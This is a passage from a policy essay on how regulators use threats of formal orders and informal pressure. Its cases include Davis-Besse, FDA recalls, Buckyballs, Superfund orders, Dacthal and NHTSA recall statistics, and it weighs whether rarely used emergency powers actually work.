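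The point about hindsight is a good one, because staff were asked about cracks and were right about them. But the unanimous vote that Meserve relied on was the second one, taken after three people had voted for the order. A correct prediction also doesn't excuse accepting a risk above the NRC's own guidelines without recording why. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the Inspector General's conclusion about money.

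Accounts also conflict over whether the threat was real. The director of the reactor office told the Inspector General that he had not been ready to issue the order on November 21, because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered the director raising such doubts. If the director is right, the order was partly a bluff, but if Meserve is right, the NRC used a credible threat to bring the shutdown forward by six weeks, about half of what it had wanted.

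It isn't clear how much the other half would have achieved. If the corrosion took four years or more, a December inspection would have found nearly the same hole. But in 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis concluding that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, in which case a December inspection might have found much less damage. The analysis calls for some caution, because FirstEnergy commissioned it for an insurance dispute and was using it to pursue a claim.

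### Was it capture?

People often trace the idea of capture to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler's examples were mostly about keeping out competitors, which is rather different from a safety agency going easy on a power plant. The federal airline regulator had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938, and railroads had helped to shape state weight limits on trucks.

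Stigler also thought that a regulation's purpose could be inferred from who gained by it. By that standard, Davis-Besse would look like capture because FirstEnergy gained seven weeks, but so would nearly any lenient decision, including a sensible one. Carpenter and Moss therefore set a stricter test. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Under their test, anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest was in terms that others can dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a new agency, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits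 of regulation but doesn't eliminate them.

The Davis-Besse case meets part of this test. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the purposes written into statutes can stand in for the public interest. The NRC's statutory job is to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety. In mid-November the director wrote that he could not assure this without an inspection. Two weeks later he let the plant run without one, after FirstEnergy had pressed its case for months.

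The evidence on intent and repetition is weaker, so the case suggests weak capture at most. FirstEnergy maintained that the plant was safe, and when GAO reported, federal investigators were still examining what the company had known. The case also involves only one decision about one plant. Ten of the 12 high-risk plants met the deadline without an order, which would be surprising if the industry controlled the agency. Some of the earlier failures seem to reflect a staff shortage. The NRC's regional office had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, and its staff were busy with other troubled plants.

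An overly high standard of proof, which staff themselves described to the Inspector General, explains more. It accounts for why an order with a sound legal basis was never issued. Meserve denied that the NRC required absolute proof. He said it would have needed a confirmed leak only for an order based on a violation, and that staff were relying on the broader safety standard. That describes the draft order fairly, but not the thinking of many of the people who had to decide on it. The cost to the owner probably made them demand more proof. The description "a reasonable judgment that turned out badly" fits the narrow prediction about nozzles better than the decision as a whole.

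The case supports only part of the argument about disuse. FirstEnergy did try to delay, but it seems to have taken the threat seriously, since it answered within hours and had offered to shut down if asked. The NRC itself doubted its power. More experience of issuing orders might have given staff clearer rules and more confidence, though one case cannot establish that. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

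## The case that pressure without an order escapes legal limits

At Davis-Besse, the NRC had the legal power to shut the plant and hesitated to use it. Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, worries instead about an agency getting companies to do things it has no power to order. In a 1997 article he called this "administrative arm-twisting." The agency threatens to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit, and the company "voluntarily" agrees.

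On this view, the threat of an order is too effective. In the bargaining model, a company should concede little when *q*, the chance of an order that stands, is close to zero. But a company that needs the same officials to approve its next product may concede a lot anyway, because it worries about what else they could do to it.

### Concessions beyond the statute

Most of the examples in *The Little Agency That Could* (Noah, 2008) involve the FDA. In the early 1990s, the agency accused several drug companies of promoting their products unlawfully. One agreed to run corrective advertisements and, for two years, to submit all its promotional material to the agency for approval. The statute generally forbids the FDA from requiring advance approval of drug advertising. According to a trade newsletter, the agency had threatened to seize the company's entire stock of the drug. Another company agreed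 to let the FDA approve the training of its sales representatives, although Noah doubts that the agency had any power over what the representatives said to doctors.

Licensing gives officials even more leverage. Procter & Gamble spent more than $200 million and nearly 25 years seeking approval for the fat substitute olestra. The FDA approved it in January 1996, days before the company's patents ran out, but warned that it would treat the approval as void from the start if the company failed to carry out certain follow-up studies. That would have bypassed the procedure Congress had set for withdrawing an approval, but a company that had invested so much and waited so long was very unlikely to object.

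Noah also cites a 1993 *Forbes* report that 84 percent of survey respondents had held back potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA for fear of retaliation. Members of Congress disagreed about whether the agency retaliated, but Noah argues that believing it does is enough to make companies give in.

Noah's complaint is that the FDA did not wait for Congress to act, and what the agency asked for may still have been reasonable. Follow-up studies of a new food additive seem like a good idea, and in 2007 Congress broadened the agency's authority to require such studies for drugs.

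The history of food recalls suggests that an agency may even prefer not to have a formal power. Before 2011, the FDA generally resisted proposals to give it explicit recall authority. Eugene Pfeifer, a food and drug lawyer whom Noah quotes, explained in 1984 that the agency feared Congress would attach slow and burdensome procedures, and that companies nearly always agreed to its requests anyway. Section 423 contains roughly the kind of procedures the agency feared, since it provides for a hearing and requires the Commissioner to order the recall personally.

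### Why a request is hard to challenge

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, a company can usually sue an agency only over a "final agency action." Broadly, an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A telephone call suggesting a recall meets neither condition. Courts have mostly taken the same view of the FDA's warning letters, which allege a violation and set a deadline for fixing it. A federal court in Texas held in 1994 that such letters "merely establish a dialogue."

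The company therefore has to choose between complying and waiting for the agency to act. If it complies, it loses the chance to dispute the allegation. The agency also doesn't have to make the findings an order would require, so even a sympathetic judge would have little to review.

In warning letters about drugs and medical devices, the FDA used to mention that it had advised government purchasers to stop dealing with the company until the problem was fixed. Delay could therefore cost a company its sales to the federal government, the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs. Noah knows of only one case, in 1992, in which a court let a company sue over such a purchasing freeze.

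A formal order can be easier to challenge in court than informal pressure. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court allowed an Idaho couple to challenge an order from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) without waiting for the agency to sue them. If the EPA had only asked them to restore the wetland it said they had filled, they would probably have had no case.

### Buckyballs

Wu defends threats in fast-changing industries partly by arguing that a company can ignore them and force the agency to take formal action. Brito replies with the example of Buckyballs, the small, powerful magnets that Maxfield & Oberton sold as a desk toy for adults. Some children swallowed them and suffered intestinal injuries. In 2010 the company recalled sets whose age label no longer met the federal standard. It later dropped about 600 retailers under new rules meant to keep the magnets away from children.

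In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) asked Maxfield & Oberton and its competitors to stop selling the magnets and recall them. Eleven companies agreed, but Maxfield & Oberton and a Denver firm, Zen Magnets, did not. CPSC staff then contacted Maxfield & Oberton's major retailers and suggested that they stop selling the magnets, and several did, including Amazon, Brookstone and Urban Outfitters. Maxfield & Oberton submitted a plan at 4 p.m. on the last day of its two-week deadline, and the next morning the agency filed its first administrative complaint in eleven years. The company was then entitled to a hearing, but it went out of business in December, before anyone ruled on whether the magnets were defective.

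Brito relies heavily on the company's founder and plays down the danger. He says the CPSC alleged 22 injuries, or about one for every 100,000 sets sold. The agency said children still needed surgery despite the warning labels. Even so, its calls to retailers are hard to defend as mere requests. Maxfield & Oberton could refuse to stop selling, but it couldn't make Amazon refuse, and Amazon had little reason to fight the agency over another company's magnets.

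Zen Magnets stayed in business and was able to challenge the CPSC in court. The agency banned the magnets by regulation in 2014, and a federal appeals court threw out the ban two years later because the agency's findings were incomplete and poorly explained. So formal review did find a flaw in the agency's reasoning, but four years after informal pressure had led stores to stop selling the magnets. The agency adopted a new magnet standard in 2022.

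### General Electric and the Superfund orders

In a case about Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous waste, General Electric (GE) argued that even a formal order can leave a company with no real chance to object. When the EPA finds that a site may present "an imminent and substantial endangerment," it can negotiate a settlement, sue the companies responsible, clean up the site itself and bill them, or issue a unilateral order requiring them to clean it up. Under its "enforcement first" policy, the EPA issued these orders whenever settlement talks failed.

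The D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Jackson* (2010) describes two options for a company that received an order. It could do the cleanup and then seek reimbursement if it was not liable or the EPA had chosen an unreasonable remedy. Or it could refuse and wait for the EPA to sue, which might take years. The statute barred it from going to court in the meantime. If it refused and lost, a judge could fine it up to $37,500 a day, or about $82 million over six years. If the EPA had done the cleanup itself, the judge could also award punitive damages of up to three times the cost.

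GE had received at least 68 of these orders and was taking part in cleanups at 79 sites where it might receive more. It called the system a "Hobson's choice" that violated the constitutional right to due process, because no sane company would risk such penalties to get a hearing. It added that an order immediately lowered a company's share price, harmed its brand and raised its borrowing costs, and that a later victory in court could not repair this damage.

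The three judges rejected both arguments. On the penalties, they started from *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court held that fines may not be so large that people are afraid to go to court. Later cases had softened this rule where the law protects a company that refuses in good faith. Under the Superfund law, a company pays a penalty only if a judge decides that the order was proper and that the company had no sufficient cause to refuse, and even then the judge can waive it. A company with a reasonable objection could therefore refuse, get its hearing and pay no fine.

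The claim based on market losses failed for a different reason. The Constitution protects property, and the court held that a company has no property right in what investors and customers think of it. The judges relied on a 1976 case in which the police had put a man's photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters," and the Supreme Court found that damage to his reputation alone did not entitle him to a hearing. The D.C. Circuit had applied the same reasoning in 1988 to an EPA report that warned against certain asbestos respirators without banning them. A company's claim over sales lost after a unilateral warning will usually fail for the same reason.

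GE also pointed out that almost every company that received an order complied. Its own expert counted 75 refusals among the 1,638 most recent recipients, a rate of 4.6 percent. The trial judge thought this refusal rate was enough to show that companies were not being forced. The appeals court added that recipients might comply because they expected the orders to hold up in court.

That is possible, but the figures can't show whether it's true, because the law makes complying the safer choice for nearly every company. Suppose a cleanup costs $10 million. A company that is not liable ends up paying nothing whether it complies or refuses, since it can recover the money if it complies. A company that is liable pays $10 million if it complies. If it refuses and the EPA does the work, it still owes the $10 million, and a judge may add up to $30 million in punitive damages as well as the daily fines.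 Legal fees aside, a company that refuses gains only the chance to keep its money for longer, so most would comply whether the EPA's orders were usually right or often wrong.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* criticizes the decision for forcing businesses through costly litigation to get a neutral hearing. It does, but GE at least had something to litigate. The EPA had to compile a record and take public comments before issuing an order, and a judge would eventually decide independently whether the company was liable. A company that gives in after a phone call gets none of these protections. The decision also makes informal pressure harder to challenge under the Due Process Clause, since even a formal order backed by heavy fines survived.

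### When persuasion becomes coercion

Courts have been much less tolerant of informal pressure when officials use it against speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable for young readers. The commission could not ban anything. In its notices, it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions and had sent the lists to the police. An officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies. The Court wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" and held that the commission's practice was censorship.

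*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) is closer to ordinary regulation. Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) endorsed, some of which broke state law. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Lloyd's and two other companies signed consent orders agreeing to pay fines and stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance, even where it was lawful. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's allegations, if true, showed that Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and urge companies to avoid it, but they may not threaten to use their powers against the companies to punish the group's speech.

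To tell the two apart, the Court looked at the official's words and tone, whether she had regulatory power over the company, whether the company took her remarks as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences for refusing. No single factor is decisive. Lakier (2026) argues that we still need to work out which officials can coerce and what kinds of threats count.

Neither case would help a food company much. An FDA official who mentions seizure while recommending a recall has made a threat by any of these measures, but selling contaminated salmon is not speech. Without a First Amendment claim, the company would have to show that the agency exceeded its statute or denied it due process, and it would face the obstacles already described. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) describes the bipartisan JAWBONE Act of June 2026, which also concerns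 pressure on speech.

The distributor in the Rhode Island case and the insurers in the New York case complied with officials' pressure, and it was the publishers and the NRA who sued. The NRA gained little from winning, because in 2025 a lower court dismissed its claim against Vullo on the ground that the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Reid (2026), in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, finds the same weakness in a more public case, in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters over the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel. Reid concludes that legal remedies are hard to get even against flagrant threats, and wants the law to require companies that carry other people's speech to refuse unlawful demands.

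### Restraint is a custom

Critics of informal pressure also point out that officials who seldom use a power may be choosing not to, and their successors can choose differently. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency, "with or without notice, hearing, or report." The law lists emergencies such as sudden surges in demand and shortages of electricity, then adds "other causes." For decades the Energy Department used this power rarely, mostly for short periods around hurricanes, heat waves and similar events, and usually because a utility or grid operator had asked.

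On May 23, 2025, the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before its owner planned to close it. Neither the owner nor the regional grid operator had asked for the order. It lasted 90 days, and the department renewed it in August and November. By the end of the year, the department had issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado. Congress had not changed the wording of the law. Campbell's owner had little reason to resist, because federal regulators let it recover its costs from electricity customers across much of the Midwest. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups went to court instead.

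These orders kept plants open, whereas a halt power would shut something down. But they show that an agency's past restraint gives a company little protection. They also affect bargaining, since the owner of any aging plant now has to consider that the agency might order it to stay open when deciding whether to close it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also raises the question of whether officials used a power for its intended purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a security label that can shut a supplier out of defense work. The designation was separate from the export-control directive the government issued against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

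Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

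Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest that Congress had other threats in mind. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argues that judges must separate real security judgments from pretexts. Pretext is plausible here because the designation grew out of a dispute over contract terms. But a supplier's ability to change how a military system behaves could also be a real concern, and two of the three appeals judges thought the government was entitled to act on it.

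Judges could consider the question only because the Pentagon had made a formal designation and Anthropic was willing to challenge it in court. If officials had only hinted at a designation during the contract talks and the company had dropped its conditions, the public record would show an ordinary contract.

### Why companies often go along

Defenders of informal action reply that it is quicker and cheaper than the alternatives, and that companies often prefer it. Noah himself reports that companies often like voluntary recalls because they get more say over how the public hears about the danger. He also notes that two major FDA proceedings under the most formal rulemaking procedure each took more than ten years. Wu thinks an industry may well choose an informal process over such delays. Brito doubts that officials will drop a mistaken threat as readily as Wu assumes, because backing down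 may damage their credibility. It is also hard to see how the CPSC could have withdrawn its calls to retailers once the magnets were off the shelves.

Companies avoid court for reasons besides fear. Parrillo (2025), in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, searched federal court dockets for lawsuits by major industries against their health and safety regulators, mainly between 2013 and 2021. Drugmakers, meat processors, carmakers, airlines and nuclear plant operators rarely sued over safety restrictions, while coal mine operators and power companies did so routinely.

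Coal mines deal with their regulator constantly, yet they still went to court, so fear of officials they would have to deal with again was probably not the main reason other industries stayed out. Parrillo thinks those other industries also share an interest with their regulator. Most of them sell to the people the agency protects, and they benefit when customers trust the agency's judgment. Nuclear operators need public confidence because people are terrified of accidents. A company that depends on public trust may recall a product because it agrees with the agency, or because fighting over safety would badly hurt its reputation.

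This weakens the claim that arm-twisting explains most voluntary measures, without ruling it out. The study counts lawsuits, and a company that objected to a mere request would usually have had nothing to sue over. Parrillo also accepts that agencies may exploit an industry's fear of bad publicity, and that a low number of lawsuits sometimes reflects industry influence over the agency.

The argument from speed is strongest when people are in danger and the agency asks only for what it could have ordered. A food company that stops selling contaminated chili on Monday, instead of after a hearing on Thursday, loses very little by skipping the hearing. The argument is much weaker for the drug company that had to clear its advertising with the FDA for two years, because nobody would have been in danger while a judge decided whether the agency could ask for that.

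## Whether rare use shows that a power works

The FDA has ordered one food recall since Congress gave it the power in January 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026). The order came in April 2018, when the agency found *Salmonella* in products containing kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects.

Some counts are higher. Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021) puts the number at three. That count probably includes the formal letters the FDA had sent to two companies by then, which section 423 requires before an order and which the FDA described to Congress as uses of its authority. The FDA reported no activity, not even a letter, for fiscal years 2015, 2019 and 2024, according to Food Safety Tech's *No FDA Mandatory Recall Activity in 2015*, the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report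 to Congress* and the FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*.

The USDA Economic Research Service's *Trends in Food Recalls*, which draws on FDA and USDA records from 2004 to 2013, reports an average of 676 food recalls a year from 2009 to 2013. If that pace continued, there have been roughly 10,000 recalls since 2011, compared with one order.

An agency can end up with a single order in very different ways. Suppose that officials ask 500 companies to recall a product. If companies fear an order, perhaps two refuse, and officials issue an order against one of them. If companies have stopped taking the power seriously, perhaps 100 refuse, and officials still manage only one order. The number of orders is

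requests × share refused × share of refusals that lead to an order,

which is 500 × 0.004 × 0.5 = 1 for the feared power and 500 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 1 for the dead one.

Counting refusals would distinguish these two possibilities, but it wouldn't show whether the power is redundant. Companies that recall products to protect their customers or to limit lawsuits would refuse just as rarely if Congress repealed the power.

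Refusals do seem to be rare in food. The Congressional Research Service describes them that way, and so did Steven Mandernach, executive director of the Association of Food and Drug Officials, at a House hearing in April 2026, according to *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends* (Henderson, 2026). So food companies probably don't ignore the FDA, although some refusals may be hidden among partial recalls. It is harder to tell whether companies would behave differently if the agency couldn't order a recall.

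To help judge whether a rarely used emergency power works, researchers could compare how companies behaved before and after the agency got the power, and compare them with companies in a similar industry whose regulator lacks it. They could also look at how quickly companies give in once officials send a formal threat, and whether their cooperation changes when the threat becomes more or less believable.

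### Before and after 2011

Food recalls more than doubled around the time the FDA got its new power, from an average of 304 a year in 2004–2008 to 676 in 2009–2013. This increase doesn't show that the power had a large effect, because the later period includes two years before the law passed, and the Economic Research Service names several other likely causes. Companies were selling more food, laboratories had become better at detecting contamination, and regulators had stepped up their oversight.

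The reasons for the recalls also suggest that the FDA's new power prompted few extra ones. The USDA Economic Research Service found that recalls for contamination with bacteria and other pathogens did not rise significantly between 2004 and 2013, while recalls for undeclared allergens nearly doubled. The agency thinks a labeling law in force since 2006 played a major part in the allergen increase. Section 423 covers both dangers, so if the new power had prompted many extra recalls, some should have involved pathogens.

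The number of recalls is a poor measure of the power's effect. Companies nearly always agreed to the FDA's requests even in 1984, according to the food and drug lawyer Eugene Pfeifer, so a recall power could do little to increase compliance. It might instead make companies act sooner or recall more of what they sold, but an annual total would not show either change.

No published study appears to estimate how gaining recall authority changed companies' behavior, in food or any other industry. The claim that the 2011 law made food companies more cooperative is plausible, but it rests on theory and a few cases.

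### Meat and other food

The USDA gets meat recalled without having the power to order recalls. Meat recalls are a natural comparison for recalls of cheese or salad, because these foods can carry many of the same bacteria and the recalls look much alike to a shopper.

The comparison with the USDA does not show that the FDA's power adds nothing, because both agencies can do a company serious harm. The USDA can rely on its inspectors. A meat plant that fights a recall of one day's sausages has to consider what else the inspectors could hold up, whereas an FDA recall order covers only the dangerous food.

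The published totals add little to the comparison because they combine the two agencies' recalls. Even separate totals would not be enough without the number of requests companies refused.

### After a formal letter

Formal threat letters are more informative because they are dated. If a company resists for months and then gives in days after receiving a letter, the letter probably contributed to its decision.

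Kasel Associates Industries, a Denver company that made pet treats, is the clearest case. The FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2013) describes a very dirty plant where every finished treat that officials sampled contained *Salmonella*, as did 48 of 87 samples from a September 2012 inspection. That fall, Kasel recalled several specific lots but refused to recall everything it had made between April and September. On February 13, 2013, the FDA sent its first letter under section 423(a), giving the company two business days to answer. Kasel announced the full recall on February 19.

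Little else seems to have changed that week. Officials had already tested the treats, and after inspecting the plant again on February 13, they decided that its repairs made a seizure or injunction unnecessary for the time being. That left the recall power as the main legal threat. The partial recalls would have counted as cooperation in an annual total, but they are also what the bargaining model predicts for a company that thinks an order is unlikely.

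The second letter went to USPlabs, a Dallas company that sold a dietary supplement called OxyElite Pro. In 2013, health officials were investigating an outbreak of hepatitis that began in Hawaii. On October 11, the FDA warned USPlabs that it had not shown one of the supplement's ingredients to be safe and could face enforcement action if it did not stop distribution immediately. The FDA sent the formal letter on November 6, and USPlabs recalled the products three days later, according to the FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015).

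This recall is harder to attribute to the threat, because the letter also contained alarming evidence. The FDA had reviewed the medical records of 46 patients and found that 27 had taken OxyElite Pro before they fell ill. One of them had died and another had needed a liver transplant. A company that read this might have recalled the supplement even if the FDA could not have ordered it to.

On March 30, 2018, the FDA sent the third letter, which gave Triangle Pharmanaturals, the Las Vegas company that packaged the kratom, 24 hours to recall it, according to Feedstuffs' *Mandatory vs. voluntary recalls and FSMA*. Triangle did nothing, and the agency ordered the recall four days after the letter. The FDA's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress* calls this the first recall order under section 423.

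Two of these three companies gave in within a week of the letter, and the FDA carried out its threat against the third. That is a good record for the power, but it covers only three cases. The FDA also chooses when to send a letter, and probably does so when its evidence is strongest.

### Refusals without an order

Two cases from 2026 are less encouraging. On March 15, the FDA announced that raw cheddar from Raw Farm, a California dairy, was the likely source of an *E. coli* outbreak. The agency had recommended that Raw Farm take its raw cheese off the market, but the company had declined. By March 30 the FDA had asked again and received no answer. Raw Farm recalled the cheese on April 2, according to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026). The outbreak sickened nine people, over half of them children under five, and put three in the hospital.

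In its public updates, the agency mentions recommendations but no formal letter. Members of Congress asked why the FDA had not ordered a recall, and whether Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s relationship with the company had played a part. Henderson reports that the FDA gave no reason for its decision. Mandernach called the decision "unusual."

A more innocent explanation is that officials who had used the power once in 15 years may have been unsure whether interviews were enough evidence, as NRC staff were unsure about Davis-Besse. When Raw Farm refused in March, the FDA was relying mainly on interviews and knew of no positive test on the cheese. Raw Farm said it had 14,000 negative test results from the period. The interviews still look like strong evidence, since in the end all seven patients who could name a brand of raw dairy named Raw Farm. Section 423 doesn't require a positive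 test, and Congress must have expected some recall orders without one, because it told the FDA to report them.

The other case involved Imperial Nougat, a small California candy maker whose labels did not mention milk, wheat or tree nuts. The FDA inspected the company on April 30 and recommended a recall on May 5. A week later, the company told one customer to take the products off its shelves, but it did not notify the others or issue a press release. The FDA then warned the public, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning after cookie company refuses to recall products* (2026). Undeclared allergens can kill, and section 423 covers them, so the FDA might have been able to order a recall here too.

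These cases suggest that some food companies don't expect a quick order if they refuse a recall. Raw Farm refused for at least 18 days during an outbreak, and its eventual recall doesn't show which pressure worked.

### Dacthal

On August 6, 2024, the EPA (2024) immediately suspended the pesticide Dacthal, or DCPA, the first time in almost 40 years that the agency had taken this kind of emergency action. Farmers sprayed Dacthal on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions to control weeds, and AMVAC Chemical Corporation was its only manufacturer.

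The dispute began in 2013, when the EPA told AMVAC to submit more than 20 studies. One of them, on how DCPA affects the thyroid in adults and the developing young, was due by January 2016. AMVAC had not submitted it by April 2022, when the EPA gave notice that it intended to suspend the product over the missing data. AMVAC submitted the study four months later. In August 2023 the EPA suspended the product because other data were still missing. By November AMVAC had supplied enough data for the EPA to lift the suspension.

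The EPA concluded from the thyroid study that some pregnant women handling DCPA could receive four to 20 times the exposure it considered safe for their unborn babies. Treated fields could remain unsafe for 25 days or more, although the labels required workers to stay out for only 12 hours. AMVAC gave up most uses on turf in December 2023 and offered changes to the farm uses, but the EPA found them inadequate. In a letter of March 27, 2024, the agency said it might cancel the pesticide or seek an emergency suspension. It issued a public warning in April, but AMVAC did not withdraw the product.

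Thirteen days after the emergency order, AMVAC wrote to the EPA that it intended to cancel all its remaining DCPA products in the United States. It later said it would do the same abroad. The EPA (2024) called this a voluntary cancellation.

The order probably changed AMVAC's mind by ending what the company gained from delay. A contested cancellation can take several years, and a manufacturer can normally keep selling in the meantime. Suppose a pesticide earns $10 million a year and a contest lasts three years. By fighting, the company can earn up to $30 million before legal fees, even if it expects to lose. An emergency suspension stops that income, so a company that expects to lose has little reason to keep fighting. This also explains why AMVAC offered partial changes beforehand. They might have satisfied the EPA, and sales continued while the agency considered them.

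The lack of emergency orders for 40 years does not prove that pesticide makers feared one. AMVAC, at least, did not fear one enough to withdraw after an explicit warning. But the years before 2022 are weaker evidence about the emergency power than they seem, because the EPA could hardly have threatened an emergency suspension based on a study it did not have. Its weakness in those years was letting a company miss a deadline for more than six years before threatening a penalty.

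### When a threat becomes more or less believable

The auto industry has the longest statistical record. NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, separately counts the recalls it "influenced", which are broadly those that follow its own investigation or testing. Its recall power is slower than an emergency order, and a carmaker that refuses can force the agency to go to court. But the counts can still help show how companies respond when a threat becomes more or less credible.

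NHTSA lost in court to General Motors in 1987, over its X-cars, and to Chrysler in 1998. If carmakers had concluded that the agency could no longer force recalls, influenced recalls should have fallen. By contrast, from 2014, after investigators linked a faulty General Motors ignition switch to 124 deaths, the agency pressed carmakers for more recalls and imposed record fines, according to Insurance Journal's *Vehicle Recalls in U.S. Fell in 2017* (2018). The vehicle recall figures below come from *All Recalls by Year* (2014) through 2000 and from NHTSA (2026) for later years.

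| Year | Vehicle recalls | Influenced by NHTSA | Influenced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 173 | 25 | 14% |
| 1987 | 197 | 38 | 19% |
| 1988 | 197 | 33 | 17% |
| 1989 | 234 | 59 | 25% |
| 1997 | 265 | 53 | 20% |
| 1998 | 365 | 85 | 23% |
| 1999 | 395 | 97 | 25% |
| 2000 | 541 | 98 | 18% |
| 2013 | 628 | 167 | 27% |
| 2014 | 771 | 124 | 16% |
| 2015 | 862 | 80 | 9% |
| 2016 | 919 | 58 | 6% |
| 2024 | 950 | 40 | 4% |
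| 2025 | 891 | 102 | 11% |

The number of recalls influenced by NHTSA did not collapse after either defeat. It dipped slightly in 1988 and then rose well above its earlier level, and it also rose after 1998. Recalls without NHTSA's influence rose as well. Carmakers may have thought that the two rulings depended on details of those cases, or they may never have worried much about a court order. The counts leave out requests that carmakers refused, where lost credibility would appear first.

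The years after 2013 fit the idea of a shadow effect better. Influenced recalls fell by almost two-thirds in three years, while other recalls rose from 461 to 861. Carmakers that expect a large fine for hiding a defect have good reason to report it before NHTSA finds it. On this reading, the fall in influenced recalls shows that the agency's threats were working.

But the same fall could mean that the agency was opening fewer investigations. The number stayed low for years after the burst of enforcement, reaching 18 in 2022, and then jumped in 2025 for unclear reasons. Even if carmakers were responding to NHTSA, they were probably responding to fines for late reporting, since the agency's power to order a recall had not changed.

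The size of the recalls may be more revealing. Between 2005 and 2025, influenced recalls made up 13 percent of vehicle recalls but covered 39 percent of the recalled vehicles. The average influenced recall was more than four times as large as the average for other recalls. Takata's airbags probably account for some of the difference. Still, carmakers have the most to lose from very large recalls, so they are most likely to need outside pressure to issue them.

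### Other reasons to recall

A company facing a possible order usually also faces lawsuits, bad publicity, fines and nervous retailers, because these all follow from the same evidence of danger. Isolating the effect of an emergency power requires a case in which the threat of an order changed while the other pressures stayed much the same.

Kasel comes close. Petco, Target, Costco and Sam's Club sold its treats, and any of them could have dropped the brand, as Amazon had dropped Buckyballs in the summer of 2012. But the stores had that option throughout the months when Kasel refused a full recall.

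In the Dacthal case, the effect of an order can be separated from that of publicity. The EPA issued a public warning in April 2024, but the dispute continued until the agency's order in August ended it. Publicity may have been unusually weak there because farmers bought the product, while the people at greatest risk were farmworkers and their unborn babies. As Parrillo points out, companies gain more from a regulator's good opinion when they sell directly to the people the regulator protects. Imperial Nougat sold to shops and ordinary consumers, so the FDA may have expected a public warning to achieve most of what an order would.

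Liability is the hardest explanation to rule out. Raw Farm put the cost of its recall at about $1.5 million while disputing that it had caused the outbreak. A company that expects sick customers to sue has good reason both to recall its product and to deny responsibility, whatever the FDA threatens. Carmakers after 2014 were also worried about lawsuits, in addition to fines.

The cases suggest that a formal threat can get a stubborn company to act, and that an order can work when a threat has not. They provide very little evidence about the much larger number of companies that recall products without an argument, most of which may never think about section 423. Manufacturers identified 96 percent of 3,934 medical device recalls in a GAO review and the FDA identified the rest, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. The FDA has used its power to order device recalls four times since 1990. Some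 manufacturers may come forward early because they know about that power, but many would surely fix a dangerous device anyway.

### What data would settle the question

The most useful record would be a list of every request an agency makes, including those made by telephone. It would give the date, what officials asked for, what evidence they had, whether they mentioned an order, how the company answered, and how much it eventually did. Researchers could then count refusals and partial fixes, and compare companies that faced similar evidence but different threats. The FDA's annual reports to Congress cover only the few cases that reach a formal letter.

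Even a complete list would take time to show whether a recall power makes companies more likely to agree to requests. Suppose that 95 percent of companies agree when the agency has no recall power and 98 percent agree when it does. A study would need about 600 requests of each kind to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. If officials prompted 4 percent of food recalls, the share the FDA identified among device recalls, 676 recalls a year would include about 27 requests. Collecting 600 would take about 22 years. Researchers would do better to measure how many days companies take to act and what share of the product they recall, since these can change even when nearly every company agrees.

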